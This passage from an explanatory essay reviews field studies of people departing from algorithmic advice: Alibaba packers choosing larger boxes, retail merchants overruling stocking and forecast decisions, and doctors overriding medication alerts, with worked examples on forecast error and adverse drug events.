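*Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studies overrides in the warehouses of the Chinese company Alibaba. Packers get instructions from an algorithm on which items to put in which box and in what order, so as to leave little empty space. They depart from these instructions for 5.8% of packages. About three quarters of their changes are to a larger box, according to Imdahl's slides on the study.

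Sun and colleagues distinguish two types of deviation from the algorithm's instructions. In an information deviation, the packer has information the algorithm lacks and a better solution. For example, the packer may see that a rigid item will not fit and use a larger box. In a complexity deviation, the packer is unwilling or unable to carry out the instructions exactly. For example, the packer may use a larger box because the items fit only after several minutes of rearranging. The researchers found evidence of both types and found that deviations made packing slower overall.

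They then built an algorithm that predicts which packages a packer is likely to move to a larger box and changes the instructions for those packages in advance. Alibaba randomly assigned orders to the old or new algorithm. Among the packages the new algorithm targeted, packers switched to a larger box 23.8% of the time, compared with 29.5% under the old algorithm. Average packing time for these packages fell by 4.5%.

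The new algorithm works whatever a packer's reason for switching, because a larger box saves time in either case. But it also accommodates packers who did not need the help. Under the old algorithm, packers used the prescribed size or a smaller one for about 70% of the targeted packages. Some of these packages would now go out in a larger box than necessary, and packing time does not measure the wasted space. The designers also accepted that some packers who could have been corrected would be accommodated instead.

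### Merchants who overrule a forecast

Merchants at a retail chain decide which products each shop stocks. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*, measured the effect of letting merchants at a car parts retailer overrule a computer's decisions. The experiment covered 4,397 products that the computer had marked for removal from certain shops. The retailer followed the computer's decisions in about 15% of those shops and the merchants' decisions in the rest.

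The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average, but they raised it for products whose sales were still growing and lowered it for mature and declining ones. A plausible reason is that a new product has little sales history for a computer to learn from. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research at another large retailer, also reports that managers improve forecasts when past data are limited or conditions uncertain. Managers can make forecasts worse when others pressure them or their incentives conflict with the company's.

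In a later experiment at a spare-parts chain, merchants could change the sales forecast that an inventory algorithm used. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, found that allowing these changes raised profitability by 4.92% compared with full automation. People may contribute more by correcting a computer's information than by reversing its decision, but the two experiments differed in other ways, so they do not test this directly.

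The later experiment covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants, according to Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele's web appendix. Merchants changed the forecast for 72 to 82% of products in the groups for which the appendix gives a figure. Nearly all the benefit came from the fifth of products that had earned the most the year before. The changes clearly reduced profits in two of the lower-earning tenths. They cut the forecasting error by about 60% for growing products but barely changed it for established ones.

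A merchant who knows something useful can still make a forecast worse. Suppose the computer's forecast is always off by 10 units, too high half the time and too low the other half. The merchant moves each forecast by 10 units in the direction that seems right. A correct move removes the error, while a wrong one doubles it to 20. Forecasters often judge accuracy by the average squared error, which is 100 if the merchant does nothing.

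| How often the merchant picks the right direction | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| 50% | 200 |
| 70% | 120 |
| 75% | 100 |
| 80% | 80 |
| 100% | 0 |

A merchant who is right 70% of the time has real knowledge, since guessing would give 50%, but the forecasts would be better without the changes. According to Kesavan and colleagues, a person's changes add variation to the forecast, so they reduce the overall error only if they offset the computer's errors by more than half of that added variation. In this experiment, the changes added 2,361 to the squared error and removed about 4,130, reducing it by roughly 1,770 overall.

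Even a complete record of what workers knew would therefore not show how often they were right to depart from the algorithm's advice. That also depends on how reliable their knowledge was and how far they departed because of it.

Profit is a fairer standard for a merchant than driving time is for a courier, because profit is close to the purpose of a merchant's job. But it can still leave out something the merchant was trying to protect, such as the loyalty of a garage that relies on one slow-selling part. If the garage took its business elsewhere two years later, after the experiment had ended, the measured profit would not include the loss.

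### Doctors who override medication alerts

When a doctor prescribes a drug, the hospital's software may warn that the patient is allergic to it, that the dose is too high or that it interacts with another drug. The doctor can usually override the alert. Researchers have asked pharmacists or other doctors to read the patient's chart and decide whether the override was appropriate. This standard is closer to the doctor's goal than driving time is to a driver's or packing speed is to a packer's.

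In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 such studies. Doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. The next table shows the range of results the review lists for individual studies, excluding studies that combined several kinds of alert. Some of these ranges differ from those in the review's summary.

| Subject of the alert | Studies | Overrides judged appropriate |
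|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 7 | 83% to 100% |
| Dose | 3 | 44% to 89% |
| Kidney function | 4 | 12% to 88% |
| Interaction between drugs | 8 | 0% to 84% |

Doctors were usually right to override allergy alerts, but results for drug interaction alerts varied widely. In three studies in intensive care units, judges found 0%, 82% and 84% of interaction overrides appropriate. The studies probably differed in which alerts the software gave, which patients the doctors were treating and what the judges counted as a good reason to override. Careless judging is an unlikely explanation, because judges agreed closely in the studies that reported agreement (0.79 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce).

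Some appropriate overrides rested on knowledge the software lacked. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* covers 4,120 alerts about patients' kidneys, of which doctors overrode 78.2%. Judges examined 289 of these overrides and found 29.4% appropriate. In most of the appropriate cases, the patient's kidney function had dropped only temporarily or was fluctuating, so one low reading was misleading. In the other 70% of cases, the software would have missed a needed correction if it had not issued an alert, but the doctors overrode the alert anyway.

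The choice of cases also affects the result. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, judges considered 68.2% of 496 overrides of drug-interaction alerts in primary care appropriate. The researchers had taken eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often. These prescribers may have had worse judgement than their colleagues, or more patients for whom the alerts were wrong, so the figure may not apply to others.

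Patient charts are incomplete too. If a patient refused the safer drug because it had made them dizzy and the doctor did not write this down, a reviewer may call the override inappropriate. Most of these studies also examined only overridden alerts, so they could not count patients who missed a suitable drug because their doctor followed a mistaken alert, which is the equivalent of a false correction.

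### Harm after an override

Some inappropriate overrides had serious consequences. Poly and colleagues report a study of intensive care units in which reviewers found 16.5 potential or definite adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017) describes an earlier study of more than 47,000 overridden alerts in intensive care. The researchers judged the vast majority of overrides appropriate and identified seven adverse drug events, which were more likely after inappropriate overrides.

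Harm can also follow a sound decision. Suppose 80 of every 100 overrides are appropriate. At the rates above, those 80 would lead to about 2.2 adverse events and the 20 inappropriate ones to about 3.3, so about 40% of the events would follow overrides that the judges approved. A system that learned only from bad outcomes would try to correct many decisions that were reasonable given what the doctor knew.

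### Overrides that are not refusals

Doctors sometimes override an alert because they want more information before they decide. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes a blood-pressure alert for patients with chronic kidney disease. Doctors overrode it 742 of the 1,243 times it appeared. In 88% of these overrides, they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. Others commented that the patient could not tolerate the recommended drug or that another doctor was responsible. Software that counted all 742 overrides as disagreement would misclassify most of them.

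Doctors can also appear to accept an alert that they later ignore. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support System*, many doctors cancelled a prescription after an alert and then ordered it again, so the researchers counted an identical prescription for the same patient within 48 hours as an override. An agent that recorded only the first response would have counted these cases as successful corrections.

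The same researchers also judged the relevance of each alert to the patient, whether or not the doctor had overridden it. They examined 382 cases from 20 kinds of alert, which they chose because doctors often overrode them. Only 7.3% of the cases involved a relevant alert, so the error was usually in the alert rather than in the doctor's response. The share of relevant alerts may be higher across all kinds.

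*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how frequent false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that doctors overlook the few alerts that could prevent harm. Suppose 7 of every 100 alerts matter and a doctor habitually dismisses all 100 without reading them. The doctor is right 93% of the time, but the software no longer prevents any of the seven errors.

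The researchers who compared harm in intensive care recommended suppressing the kinds of alert that doctors rightly override, according to CRICO, which insures Harvard's hospitals against malpractice claims. Doctors would then see fewer alerts and have more reason to read each one. But the software would give no warning in the rare cases where such an alert would have been correct.
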